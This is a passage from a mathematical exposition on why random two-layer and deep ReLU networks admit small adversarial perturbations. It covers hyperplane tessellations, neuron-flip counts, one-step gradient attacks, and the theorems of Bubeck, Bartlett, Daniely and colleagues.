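The tessellation theorem also limits the size of cells. No hyperplane separates two points in the same cell, so if every separating fraction is within $\tau$ of $\theta/\pi$, then $\theta/\pi$ is at most $\tau$ for these two points. Plan and Vershynin prove this limit directly with a required number of hyperplanes that grows only as $\tau^{-4}$.

They also cite a sharper result for sparse unit vectors, those with at most $s$ non-zero coordinates, for which on the order of $\tau^{-1}s\log(d/\tau)$ hyperplanes are enough. Setting $s = d$ covers the whole sphere, so when inputs have length $\sqrt d$, every cell has diameter at most about $d^{3/2}/k$ times a logarithmic factor.

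The nearest wall of a typical input's cell is about $1/k$ away, so a cell's longest extent can be up to roughly $d^{3/2}$ times its shortest. In a network with fewer neurons than input dimensions, this ratio has no limit, because some direction is perpendicular to every weight vector and moving along it flips no signs.

These results depend on the distribution of the weights. Dirksen and Mendelson consider weights that are all $+1$ or $-1$, without biases. The inputs $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$ and $(1, -0.9, 0, \dots)$ are 42 degrees apart, yet no such hyperplane separates them, because the first coordinate always determines the sign. By the angle rule, a Gaussian hyperplane would separate them 23% of the time.

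Randomly shifting the hyperplanes, which corresponds to adding random biases, fixes this. Dirksen and Mendelson prove that, even for these weights, if the shifts are spread evenly over a suitable range, the fraction of hyperplanes that separate two points is at least a constant times their distance and at most a slowly growing factor times it, for all pairs that are not too close. The cells are also small in this case.

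### Crossing the nearest hyperplanes first

The theorems so far limit what an attacker can do. A simple strategy gives an idea of what is achievable. The attacker ranks the neurons by how close their hyperplanes are to $x$ and looks for the shortest move that crosses the nearest $m$ hyperplanes.

The nearest hyperplane is about $1.25/k$ away on average, and as long as $j$ is much smaller than $k$, the $j$-th nearest is about $j$ times as far. In high dimension, a moderate number of random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The cheapest way to cross all $m$ hyperplanes is then to cover each distance separately, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths add up:

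$$R^2 \approx \sum_{j=1}^m\left(\frac{1.25j}{k}\right)^2 \approx \frac{\pi}{6}\,\frac{m^3}{k^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \approx (1.4\,kR)^{2/3}.$$

For $k = 10{,}000$ and $R = 1$ this gives about 580 flips. The weight vectors are not quite perpendicular, which makes the move a little longer. Correcting for that lowers the number to about 540, still more than nine times the 57 flips of a fixed move. This estimate is heuristic, and none of the papers proves it. It holds only while $m$ is well below $d$, because a move has only $d$ coordinates to satisfy all these conditions.

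The exponent of two thirds has a published counterpart in a proof from *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations* (Dirksen, Mendelson and Stollenwerk, 2022). The proof considers Gaussian hyperplanes with random shifts and a ball around the origin. It uses the same attack, which picks the hyperplanes with the smallest shifts and crosses all of them together.

The proof that one move can do this uses the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem, which guarantees that a random linear map into few enough dimensions sends a convex body to a set that contains a large round ball. The attacker can therefore move the chosen weighted inputs to any combination of values inside that ball. In the scaling used here, the number of flips is at least a constant times the smaller of $(kR)^{2/3}$ and $d$.

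Hyperplanes in a network without biases have no shifts, but the setting is nearly the same. For a move perpendicular to $x$, the value $w_\ell\cdot x$ acts as the shift, and it is independent of the component of $w_\ell$ perpendicular to $x$, which is the only part that determines the effect of the move.

Dirksen and colleagues use this attack to disprove, for random hyperplanes, Plan and Vershynin's conjecture about tessellations, which said that on the order of $\tau^{-2}w(K)^2$ hyperplanes are always enough. For the ball around one input, the conjecture would imply a uniform error of about $w\sqrt k$, or 180 flips in the example with the constant set to 1. The targeted move flips three times as many, and since $k^{2/3}$ grows faster than $\sqrt k$, the conjecture fails whatever the constant. For the shifted version, Dirksen and colleagues prove that some sets need on the order of $\tau^{-3}w(K)^2$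 hyperplanes. They also show that their upper bound is optimal for convex bodies, up to logarithms.

### How much better an attacker could do

Crossing the nearest hyperplanes may not be the best strategy. With thousands of neurons to choose from, an attacker could look for groups whose weight vectors happen to point in similar directions, and cross their hyperplanes with a smaller perturbation.

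For widths up to $d\log^3d$, Bubeck and colleagues limit the number of flips with a second argument that needs no grid of moves. Few neurons have a weighted input close to zero, and the matrix $W$ whose rows are the weight vectors stretches any move by at most a factor of its largest singular value $\|W\|$, which is about $1+\sqrt{k/d}$. A neuron whose weighted input is not close to zero flips only if the move shifts that input a long way, and the limit on stretching means that a move can do this to only a few neurons.

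They conclude that no move of length up to $\sqrt k/\log^6 d$ flips more than $300k/\log^3 d$ neurons. As a fraction of the pattern, this limit tends to zero as $d$ grows, but the constants make the bound useless at ordinary sizes. At $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10{,}000$, it allows up to 58% of the neurons to flip under moves shorter than 0.0004. Within the permitted widths, the radius reaches 1 only when $d$ is above $10^{13}$.

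Keeping track of the constants makes the same idea much stronger. A flipped neuron satisfies $|w_\ell\cdot\delta|\ge|w_\ell\cdot x|$. Square this and add it up over the $m$ flipped neurons. The left side comes to at most $\|W\|^2R^2$. The right side is at least the sum of the $m$ smallest squares, which the previous calculation put at $\pi m^3/(6k^2)$. Hence

$$m \le (1.4\,kR\,\|W\|)^{2/3}$$

to a good approximation. In the example $\|W\|$ is about 2.8, and no move of length 1 can flip more than about 1,150 neurons. The true maximum should lie between 540 and 1,150, or 5% to 12% of the pattern. That is far below the 6,830 neurons whose hyperplanes pass within distance 1 of the input.

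This upper bound becomes loose for much wider networks, because $\|W\|$ grows like $\sqrt{k/d}$. The growth rate of $(kR)^{2/3}$ still holds up to widths of about $d^{3/2}/R$. An older theorem that Dirksen and colleagues quote gives an error of this order for the ball, and its condition on $k$ is mild for a set this small. The simple attack is therefore optimal over this range, up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

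Beyond that width, aiming the move helps less and less. An attack that crosses the nearest hyperplanes first can cross at most about $d$ of them, while the number crossed by a fixed move keeps growing in proportion to $k$. At $d = 3{,}072$ and $R = 1$, a fixed move crosses more than $d$ hyperplanes once the network has around 535,000 neurons.

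## From few flips to an adversarial example in two-layer networks

Limiting the number of flips also limits how much the gradient can change near an input. To prove that an adversarial example exists, we also need to know the size of the output, which a step has to bring past zero, and the length of the gradient, which determines how fast a step does so. In a random two-layer ReLU network, both are of order 1, whatever the dimension and the width.

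### The theorem

Theorem 2 of Bubeck and colleagues applies to any fixed input $x$ of length $\sqrt d$ and any permitted failure probability $\gamma$. In the preprint, it assumes that

$$k \ge C_1\, d\log^2 d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{\log d} \ge C_2 \log^4(k)\,\log(1/\gamma),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed constants. Then, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, a single step $\eta\nabla f(x)$ reverses the sign of the output, and its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$. The number $\eta$ has the opposite sign to $f(x)$. In the published version, its size is a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}/\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. An attacker therefore needs the gradient and the sign of the output, but not the output's size.

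The permitted step length depends only weakly on $\gamma$. Reducing the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million lengthens the step by a factor of 1.7. For fixed $\gamma$, the step is of order 1 in length, or about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length.

The second condition caps the width at roughly $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If we ignore the constants, $d\log^2 d$ exceeds this cap until $d$ reaches about 125,000, so no widths are allowed in lower dimensions. The preprint's theorem therefore describes what happens as $d$ grows and gives no guarantee for a small image.

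Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham proved in 2020 that gradient descent with many steps finds adversarial examples when the width $k$ is much smaller than the input dimension $d$. They conjectured that this restriction was unnecessary. Theorem 2 covers networks with $k$ much larger than $d$ and shows that one step of gradient descent is enough.

### The output and the gradient are of order 1

The output has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.71. To bound it with high probability, Bubeck and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which says that a sum of independent terms rarely strays more than a few standard deviations from its mean, provided that very large terms are rare enough. They obtain

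$$|f(x)| \le \sqrt{2L} + L\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}, \qquad\text{where } L = \log(2/\gamma).$$

For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the bound is 3.3. The output is nearly Gaussian at this width, and its absolute value stays below 1.8 in 99% of draws.

The gradient needs more care. The active neurons have weight vectors that lean towards $x$, so we can't treat them as ordinary Gaussian vectors.

Bubeck and colleagues avoid this problem by projecting out $x$, which means keeping only the component of each vector perpendicular to the input. For a Gaussian weight vector, this component is independent of $w_\ell\cdot x$, and therefore of whether the neuron is on. If $m$ neurons are on, the projected gradient is a sum of $m$ independent Gaussian vectors of length about 1, divided by $\sqrt k$. Its length is close to $\sqrt{m/k}$, which is about 0.71 because about half the neurons are on. Projection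 never lengthens a vector, so the full gradient is at least as long.

In the running example, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the gradient's length is within 3% of 0.71 in about 95% of draws.

### How much the gradient changes

Take a fixed move of length $R$ first. It flips a fraction $R/(\pi\sqrt d)$ of the neurons, and the sum of the flipped terms has a length equal to the square root of that fraction:

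$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{R}{\pi}}\; d^{-1/4}.$$

For $d = 3{,}072$ and $R = 1$ this is 0.076, compared with 0.71 for the gradient itself. The width cancels because a wider network has more flips but each one contributes less.

The rate $d^{-1/4}$ is slow. Halving the change requires an input dimension 16 times as large, and $d$ would have to be about 40 million for a move of length 1 to change the gradient by only 1% of the gradient's length.

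The net argument described earlier extends this to every move in a ball. Each grid point pairs a move with a unit vector $v$, and the change in the gradient along $v$ is typically only $1/\sqrt d$ of the full change. But the grid has up to about $e^{10d\log(Rk)}$ points, and the largest of that many Gaussian variables can reach about $\sqrt{20\,d\log(Rk)}$ standard deviations. The factors of $\sqrt d$ cancel, so allowing for all grid points multiplies the change for a fixed move by at most about $\sqrt{20\log(Rk)}$, or 14 in the example, apart from a correction of order $\sqrt{d/k}\,\log(Rk)$ that Bernstein's inequality adds for occasional large terms.

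Between a grid point and its neighbours, fewer than $4d$ neurons flip. The proof then needs the sum of so few random weight vectors to be short, whichever neurons they are. There are at most $k^{4d}$ sets $S$ of up to $4d$ neurons, and a union bound over all of them gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big\|\sum_{\ell\in S} a_\ell w_\ell\Big\| \le 9\sqrt{\frac dk}\,\sqrt{\log 4k},$$

leaving out a negligible term. Bubeck and colleagues apply this twice, to the neurons that switch on and to those that switch off. For $d = 3{,}072$, the two bounds add up to 3.9 with a million neurons, which is several times the gradient's length, and to 0.15 with a billion.

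Putting the pieces together, they prove that with high probability every move of length up to $R$ changes the gradient by at most

$$20\,R^{1/4}\sqrt{\Lambda}\left(\frac{\log d}{d}\right)^{1/8} + 40\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dk}, \qquad\text{where } \Lambda = \log(Rk).$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first term shrinks like $d^{-1/8}$, even more slowly than the $d^{-1/4}$ for a fixed move. The slower rate comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Bubeck and colleagues use to separate the size of $w_\ell\cdot v$ from the chance $P$ that the neuron flips. This puts a factor of $\sqrt P$ in the variance, where a direct calculation gives a term proportional to $P$. The proof identifies the right mechanism, but with the constants as printed, the bound falls below half the gradient's length only when $d$ exceeds $10^{23}$, which is too large for the bound to be useful for any real network.

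### Three scales, and why ReLU needs a flip count

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales around an input. Macroscopic moves are about as long as the input, so they turn it by a large angle and flip a sizeable share of the neurons. The function may be very complicated over such distances. Mesoscopic moves are much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and the gradient hardly changes over them. The step that reverses the output's sign has length about 1, so it is mesoscopic. Microscopic moves are much shorter than 1 and cause difficulties only for ReLU.

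For a smooth activation function, a bound on second derivatives is enough. The curvature of $f$ along a fixed unit vector $u$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_\ell a_\ell\,(w_\ell\cdot u)^2\,\psi''(w_\ell\cdot x).$$

Each $(w_\ell\cdot u)^2$ is about $1/d$ and the random signs partly cancel, so the sum is of order $1/d$. The bound for the worst direction $u$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so the curvature is at most about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. A move of length $R$ then changes the gradient by at most about $R/\sqrt d$, which is small when the move is much shorter than the input.

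Theorem 1 of Bubeck and colleagues establishes this for every non-constant activation function that is Lipschitz and has a Lipschitz derivative, meaning that neither the function nor its slope changes faster than some fixed rate. The width $k$ must be at least a constant times $\log^3(1/\gamma)$, which doesn't depend on $d$. The theorem also requires $d$ to be at least a constant times $\log(k/\gamma)\log(1/\gamma)$, so the width can be as large as $e^{cd}$ for some small constant $c$. As with ReLU, one gradient step of length of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ reverses the sign.

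None of this works for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is infinite. The gradient jumps at the hyperplanes and is constant between them, so we have to count how many hyperplanes the move crosses.

Bartlett and colleagues allow for sudden jumps in the gradient by using a weaker form of smoothness, in which a move of length $r$ may change the gradient by up to $\epsilon + \phi(r)$, where $\phi$ is an increasing function. The constant $\epsilon$ accounts for jumps over arbitrarily short distances. The linear argument still holds if $\epsilon + \phi(r)$ is much smaller than the size of the gradient, and in ReLU networks $\epsilon$ shrinks as the width grows.

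*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) follows the same plan for random convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. It shows that, for constants $a$ and $C$, the output is at most $a$, the gradient's length is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$. Following the gradient over that distance changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to reverse its sign. The proof requires a continuous second derivative, which ReLU lacks, and the paper only conjectures that similar ideas work for ReLU.

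### The one-step lemma

The last part of the proof turns these bounds into a change of sign. It uses the one-step lemma of Bubeck and colleagues, which the first section described in words. For any number $\eta$, its exact form is

$$\left|f\!\left(x+\frac{\eta\,\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\right)-\big(f(x)+\eta\big)\right| \le |\eta|\,\sup_{\|\delta\|\le|\eta|/\|\nabla f(x)\|}\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

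Here $\eta$ is the change the step would cause if $f$ were linear. To prove the lemma, we replace $\eta$ on the left by $t\eta$ and let $t$ run from 0 to 1. The rate of change of $f$ with respect to $t$ is the inner product of the step with the gradient at the current point. This rate would be $\eta$ if the gradient stayed constant, and it differs from $\eta$ by at most $|\eta|$ times the relative change in the gradient. Averaging over the path gives the result.

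In the published version, the bounds for ReLU simplify to $|f(x)|\le 2\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)}$ and $\|\nabla f(x)\|\ge 1/4$. Let $\eta$ have size $4\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)}$ and the opposite sign to $f(x)$. If the gradient changes by less than half its length along the step, the output moves by more than $2\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)}$ in the direction of zero, so it changes sign.

The step is then at most $16\sqrt{\log(2/\gamma)}$ long. For $\gamma = 0.01$ this bound is 37, or two thirds of the input's length when $d = 3{,}072$, which would hardly count as a small perturbation. The distance actually needed is much shorter.

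### How long the step really is

The ratio $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which for a linear function is the distance to the nearest sign change, has a simple distribution in a random ReLU network without biases. Since $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$, the ratio depends only on the direction of the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues show that, given its length, the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. The active neurons have weight vectors that lean towards $x$, but each is multiplied by a random sign, which restores the symmetry.

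So $f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ is the component of a vector of length $\sqrt d$ along a random direction, which in high dimension is very nearly standard Gaussian. The width doesn't affect this distribution, as long as at least one neuron is on. The median absolute value of a standard Gaussian is about 0.67, so half of all networks need a step shorter than that. One in ten needs a step longer than 1.64, and one in a hundred needs one longer than 2.58.

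The order of this distance is optimal in general. Daniely and Mehalel point out that even for a random linear function, with high probability no perturbation much shorter than $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ changes the sign.

These figures treat the network as linear. It turns out to be much closer to linear along the gradient than the change of 0.076 suggests, because the one-step lemma allows for the worst case, where the whole change in the gradient points along the step. Most of it is at right angles to the step and has no effect on the slope. In the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and one can work out the average effect of a gradient step from their covariances. A step that turns the input by a small angle $\theta$ changes the output by $1-\theta/\pi$ times as much as it would change a linear function, up to a far smaller correction.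 The shortfall $\theta/\pi$ is exactly the probability that a neuron flips. (This calculation does not come from any of the papers.)

The table shows the values of these formulas for four input dimensions. The second is the dimension of an MNIST digit, the third of a small colour image, and the last of a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

| Input dimension $d$ | Median step, relative to the input's length | Change in the gradient for a move of length 1, relative to its length | Shortfall from linearity along a gradient step of length 1 |
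|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 784 | 2.4% | 15% | 1.1% |
| 3,072 | 1.2% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 150,528 | 0.17% | 4.1% | 0.08% |

Even at $d = 100$, the output is almost linear along the step. This helps explain why the attack succeeds in simulations on networks far smaller than those the theorem covers.

### One direction for almost every input

The gradient depends on the input, but an attacker can do nearly as well with a direction that does not. Bubeck and colleagues remark, without giving the details, that their proof for ReLU also works for a step along

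$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^k a_\ell w_\ell .$$

To see why, we can split the sum into the neurons that are on at $x$ and those that are off. The active neurons contribute exactly the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. The inactive ones contribute a random vector of about the same length, 0.71, nearly perpendicular to the gradient. So $v$ has length about 1 and makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the gradient. This is true at almost any input, although which neurons are active varies with the input.

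The output therefore rises at a rate of about 0.5 along $v$, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the attacker needs a step 1.41 times as long. The median step length is 0.95. The bound on the gradient's change holds for every move in the ball, including this one, so the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The direction is universal only up to sign. Adding a positive multiple of $v$ raises the output, so it can flip the output's sign only for inputs where the output is negative. The other inputs need a step in the opposite direction. A step of length 3.7 with the right sign is enough for about 99% of inputs, provided that they were chosen without looking at the weights.

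Bubeck and colleagues connect this with the universal perturbations other researchers have found in practice, which work across both inputs and networks. Their construction explains only why a perturbation works across inputs. Two independently drawn random networks have nearly perpendicular vectors $v$, so a perturbation designed for one would have little effect on the other.

A related result holds when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, moving any data point along a single direction perpendicular to the subspace can flip its label. The direction is the same for every input, and only the length of the step changes. This direction also differs from the gradient.

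### Widths the proof does not reach

The net argument fails when $k$ is close to $d$, because it allows $4d$ flips, enough to include every neuron in the network. The resulting bound on the gradient's change contains the factor $\sqrt{d/k}$, so it is useful only when $k$ exceeds $d$ by a factor of order $\log^2 d$. The preprint therefore left a range of widths that neither its own theorem nor the earlier one for narrow networks covered.

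The published version closes the gap. For widths between roughly $\log^6 d$ and $d\log^3 d$, it bounds the number of flips using the argument about how far the weight matrix can stretch a move, and then bounds the sum of the flipped terms for every set of neurons of that size. The bound on the gradient's change now falls only like $1/\log d$, but it still tends to zero. Theorem 2 in this version only requires the width to be at least a constant times $\log^6(d)\log(1/\gamma)$.

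The width $k$ has to grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$, because all the output coefficients $a_\ell$ have the same sign with probability $2^{1-k}$. In that case, the output of a ReLU network never changes sign, so no adversarial example exists.

The proof fails for widths exponential in $d$. A wider network has more hyperplanes in any small region, so the grid has to be finer, and the logarithm of the number of grid points grows like $d\log k$. Allowing for all of them multiplies the change in the gradient by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log k}$. For a fixed move, the change is of order $d^{-1/4}$, so even without the loss from Cauchy–Schwarz, the product stays small only while $\log k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt d$. The proof by Bubeck and colleagues therefore covers widths of $\exp(d^\rho)$ for any $\rho$ below 1/2, but no further. With a smooth activation function, the change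 for a fixed move is of order $d^{-1/2}$, and the same reasoning allows $\log k$ to grow almost in proportion to $d$.

The limit on width seems to come from the grid rather than the networks, because neither the median step of 0.67 nor the change of 0.076 for a fixed move depends on the width. Bubeck and colleagues leave the case of exponential width open, though they suspect that it is different in nature, at least for ReLU. Montanari and Wu call the upper limits on width "somewhat puzzling", because exponentially wide networks generalise much like narrower ones. They prove by a different method that one gradient step succeeds without any such limit.

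## What happens in deep random networks

With a second hidden layer, some of the surfaces where neurons switch are not flat. Let $W_1$ be the matrix whose rows are the first layer's weight vectors, and let $\psi$ be the ReLU, applied to each coordinate. A second-layer neuron with weight vector $w$ switches where $w\cdot\psi(W_1x)=0$. This surface is flat inside each first-layer cell, where $\psi(W_1x)$ is linear in $x$, but the linear function changes from cell to cell. The surface therefore bends where it crosses a first-layer hyperplane, and a straight line can cross it several times.

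For a fixed move, the angle rule still works one layer at a time. The second layer's weights are independent of the first layer's, so a second-layer neuron flips with probability $\theta_1/\pi$, where $\theta_1$ is the angle between the two inputs' images after the first layer. A wide ReLU layer hardly changes small angles. In the running example, with $d = 3{,}072$ and a fixed move of length 1, each hidden layer of 10,000 neurons has about 57 flips. The resulting changes in the gradient are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squares add up. With $L$ hidden layers, the gradient's relative change is about $\sqrt{L}$ times the 11% for one layer, or 33% for ten. (This estimate is a calculation for very wide layers and does not come from the papers.)

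A move chosen after seeing the weights is harder to control, because its first-layer flips can shift the second layer's inputs in the direction that causes the most flips there.

### Layers that shrink

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) covers random networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that, with probability tending to 1 as $d$ grows, gradient flow starting from any fixed input of length $\sqrt d$ reverses the output's sign within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so its path can turn as the gradient changes direction.

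The proof shows only that the gradient stays long everywhere near $x$, not that it stays nearly constant. This is enough for a path that keeps following the gradient.

The first part of the argument counts flips. With high probability, a fixed share of the neurons in each layer have a weighted input above some constant $c$. A shrinking random layer stretches a move by at most a constant factor, so a move of length $\sqrt{\log d}$ changes each layer's list of weighted inputs by a vector of length at most $C\sqrt{\log d}$. A neuron that starts above $c$ needs a change of at least $c$ to switch off. If $m$ such neurons switch off, the squared length of the change is at least $mc^2$, and therefore

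$$m \le \frac{C^2\log d}{c^2}.$$

For instance, if the weighted inputs change by a vector of length 5 and $c$ is 0.5, at most 100 of these neurons can switch off. The bound depends only on the length of the change and on $c$, so it holds even though the switching surfaces are bent.

This count leaves out neurons that start close to zero and neurons that switch on. Neither can harm the argument, because Daniely and Schacham next use a property called $c$-surjectivity. A matrix is $c$-surjective if it maps the unit ball to a set that contains a ball of radius $c$ around the origin. A matrix with a single row is $c$-surjective exactly when the row has length at least $c$. Switching off a neuron removes one column from the next layer's weight matrix. They prove that a random matrix with far more columns than rows stays surjective, with some smaller constant, whichever columns one removes, provided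 that a fixed fraction remains. Neurons that switch on add columns, which can only enlarge the image of the ball.

The matrix $W$ must be wide because the argument uses a union bound over a grid of unit vectors $y$ with one coordinate per row. For a fixed $y$, the entries of $y^\top W$ are independent Gaussians, one per column. With the usual scaling, even the fifth of these entries that are smallest in absolute value have a Euclidean norm of about 0.065. The probability that this norm is much smaller is exponentially small in the number of columns. The size of a suitable grid is exponential only in the number of rows, so the union bound works when there are far fewer rows than columns.

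The gradient of a network with $t$ weight matrices is the product of these matrices with the columns of inactive neurons removed. If each factor is $c$-surjective, the gradient has length at least $c^t$ at every point of the ball. Following the gradient flow along a path of length $c^{-t}\sqrt{\log d}$ then changes the output by at least $\sqrt{\log d}$, which with high probability exceeds the size of the original output.

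The theorem only requires the last hidden layer's width to tend to infinity, but its proof uses a result that requires this width to grow faster than $\log d$. The constants are also poor. The proof keeps at least a fifth of the columns and then halves 0.065, so $c$ is at most about 0.03. Even with a single hidden layer, the guaranteed path is shorter than the input only when $d$ is above roughly 15 million.

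### A theorem for most widths

Bartlett and colleagues removed the condition that layers shrink, and replaced the winding path with a single gradient step. Let the hidden layers have widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, and let $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest of these widths and the input dimension $d$. Their Theorem 1.1 assumes that

$$n_{\min} \ge (C_1L\log n_{\max})^{C_2L}\,\log(1/\gamma).$$

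Then, for any fixed input of length $\sqrt d$, one step of length at most $C_3^L\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ along the gradient reverses the output's sign with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ do not depend on the network.

For fixed depth, the condition holds in high dimension whenever every width is at most a fixed power of every other, so layers may widen, narrow and widen again. It fails when one layer is exponentially wider than another. The permitted gap between widths shrinks as the network gets deeper, because $L$ appears in the exponent.

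Like the earlier two-layer theorem, this theorem is asymptotic, but it needs even larger dimensions. The exponent $C_2L$ is $240L$ in the proof, so even with one hidden layer and $C_1 = 1$, the condition can't hold until the dimension reaches about $10^{781}$.

### One term per layer

Let $D_j(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer $j$ that is on at $x$ and a 0 for each that is off. With two hidden layers, the gradient is the row vector $W_3D_2(x)W_2D_1(x)W_1$. Its difference between two inputs splits into two terms:

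$$\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y) = W_3D_2(x)W_2\,[D_1(x)-D_1(y)]\,W_1 \;+\; W_3\,[D_2(x)-D_2(y)]\,W_2D_1(y)W_1 .$$

The first term contains only the first layer's flips, and the second term only the second layer's. Multiplying out the terms confirms the formula, because the mixed product, with the pattern of $x$ in the second layer and that of $y$ in the first, appears once with each sign and cancels. Deeper networks have one such term per hidden layer. In each term, the layers above the flips have the pattern of $x$ and the layers below have the pattern of $y$.

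This arrangement is useful because $x$ is fixed while $y$ ranges over a ball, so everything above the flipped layer is a single random row vector that does not change with $y$. This vector replaces the output coefficients $a_\ell/\sqrt k$ of the two-layer network, and the problem reduces to counting flips in a single layer.

The patterns depend on the same weights that appear next to them in the product, so one can't treat the factors as independent. Bartlett and colleagues get around this by deciding whether each neuron with a weighted input of exactly zero counts as on by tossing a fair coin. The coin has no effect on the output and matters only in unusual cases, such as when every neuron in the previous layer is off.

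Multiplying all the weights entering one neuron by $-1$ leaves their distribution unchanged, because Gaussian weights are symmetric, but it switches the neuron's state between on and off. (A neuron with a weighted input of zero would not switch, which is why the coin is needed.) If we also multiply the weights leaving the neuron by $-1$, the two minus signs cancel in the matrix product, so only the neuron's state changes. At any one fixed input, the product therefore has the same distribution as if coin tosses, independent of the weights, had set every neuron's state. This remains true after any fixed list of changes to the pattern, which lets Bartlett and colleagues allow for flips.

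By the same symmetry, the gradient at $x$ is equally likely to point in any direction at every depth, so the ratio $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ still has a median of about 0.67, as with two layers. The factor $C_3^L$ in the theorem arises because the proof bounds the output and the gradient separately, and loses a factor in each at every layer. In fact both shrink by about $\sqrt2$ per layer in this scaling, which leaves their ratio alone. (The step written out in the proof also has a factor of $\log d$ that the theorem does not need.)

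### Bottleneck layers

Bartlett and colleagues use a net argument, as in the two-layer case, to bound the flips for every move in a ball. The net's size depends on the narrowest layer so far, counting the input as a layer. They call this layer the bottleneck.

Suppose an input with 3,072 coordinates passes through a layer of 100 neurons and then one of 10,000. At the narrow layer, the image of a ball of inputs lies in 100 dimensions, and no later layer can add dimensions to it, however wide. A grid over this image is therefore enough for all later layers, and the logarithm of its number of points is proportional to 100 rather than to 3,072.

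Reducing the grid's dimension is essential because narrow layers fluctuate more than wide ones. With a grid in $D$ dimensions, the union bound guarantees only that a layer of width $n$ stretches no vector by more than a factor of about $\sqrt{D/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $D$ is the width of the narrowest layer so far, this factor is at most 1. A grid over the original input ball would give a factor of 5.5 at a layer of 100 neurons, and such factors multiply from layer to layer. Bartlett and colleagues therefore cut the network into segments at successive bottlenecks and build a new grid at the start of each segment.

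A bottleneck also helps the attacker. In the example, the image of $x$ at the narrow layer, before the ReLU, has length about 10. A fixed move of length 1 shrinks in the same proportion as $x$, so its image is still 1.8% as long as the image of $x$. But a move aimed along the narrow layer's weight vectors keeps its length, which is about 10% of the length of the image of $x$. It therefore turns that image through a larger angle, which causes more flips in later layers. Accordingly, the radius over which Bartlett and colleagues prove near-linearity is $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ divided by a power of $L\log n_{\max}$, instead of a multiple of $\sqrt d$.

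The flip count in a given layer then depends on how its width compares with the bottleneck's:

- If the layer is at most moderately wider, the earlier argument from the limited stretching of a move applies. It extends the count of Daniely and Schacham.
- If the layer is much wider, the grid argument of Bubeck and colleagues applies, with the bottleneck's width in place of $d$ in the bound of $4d$ flips between a grid point and its neighbours.

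In both cases the layer's term in the gradient difference is small. Adding up the $L$ terms shows that the gradient changes by a vanishing fraction of its length, and the one-step argument from the two-layer case finishes the proof.

### Why very deep networks are nearly constant

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some limit on depth is unavoidable. Their Theorem 3.1 covers networks with at least $d^3$ hidden layers, all of the same width $k$, where $k$ lies between $(Ld)^{20}$ and $e^{\sqrt L}$. For large enough $d$, with probability at least 0.9, every two inputs $x$ and $y$ of equal length satisfy

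$$\frac{|f(x)-f(y)|}{|f(x)|} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}} .$$

When the right-hand side is below 1, the network's output has the same sign for all inputs, so no perturbation of any size can change it. The probability is only 0.9 because the nearly constant output is random and may be close to zero.

The reason is that each ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in angle. In the limit of infinite width, two inputs at angle $\theta$ have images at an angle $\theta'$ given by

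$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The angle rule explains this formula. When $\cos\theta$ rises by a small amount, $\cos\theta'$ rises by $1-\theta/\pi$ times as much, where $1-\theta/\pi$ is the probability that a neuron does not flip between the two inputs. Adding up these changes from $\theta=0$ gives the formula. Opposite inputs, at 180 degrees, become perpendicular after one layer because they activate entirely different neurons. Perpendicular inputs become 71 degrees apart.

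For small angles, we can write the formula as $\cos\theta' = \cos\theta + (\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta)/\pi$. The last bracket is about $\theta^3/3$, and $\cos\theta$ is about $1-\theta^2/2$, so

$$\theta' \approx \theta - \frac{\theta^2}{3\pi}.$$

The angle lost at each layer is proportional to the square of the angle, so depth affects distant inputs far more than close ones. After $L$ layers, $1/\theta$ has grown by about $L/(3\pi)$. All angles well above $3\pi/L$ therefore end up near $3\pi/L$, while much smaller ones hardly change. In the running example, the adversarial step turns the input by 0.018 radians, and ten layers reduce this angle by only 2%. Halving it takes about $3\pi\sqrt d \approx 520$ layers.

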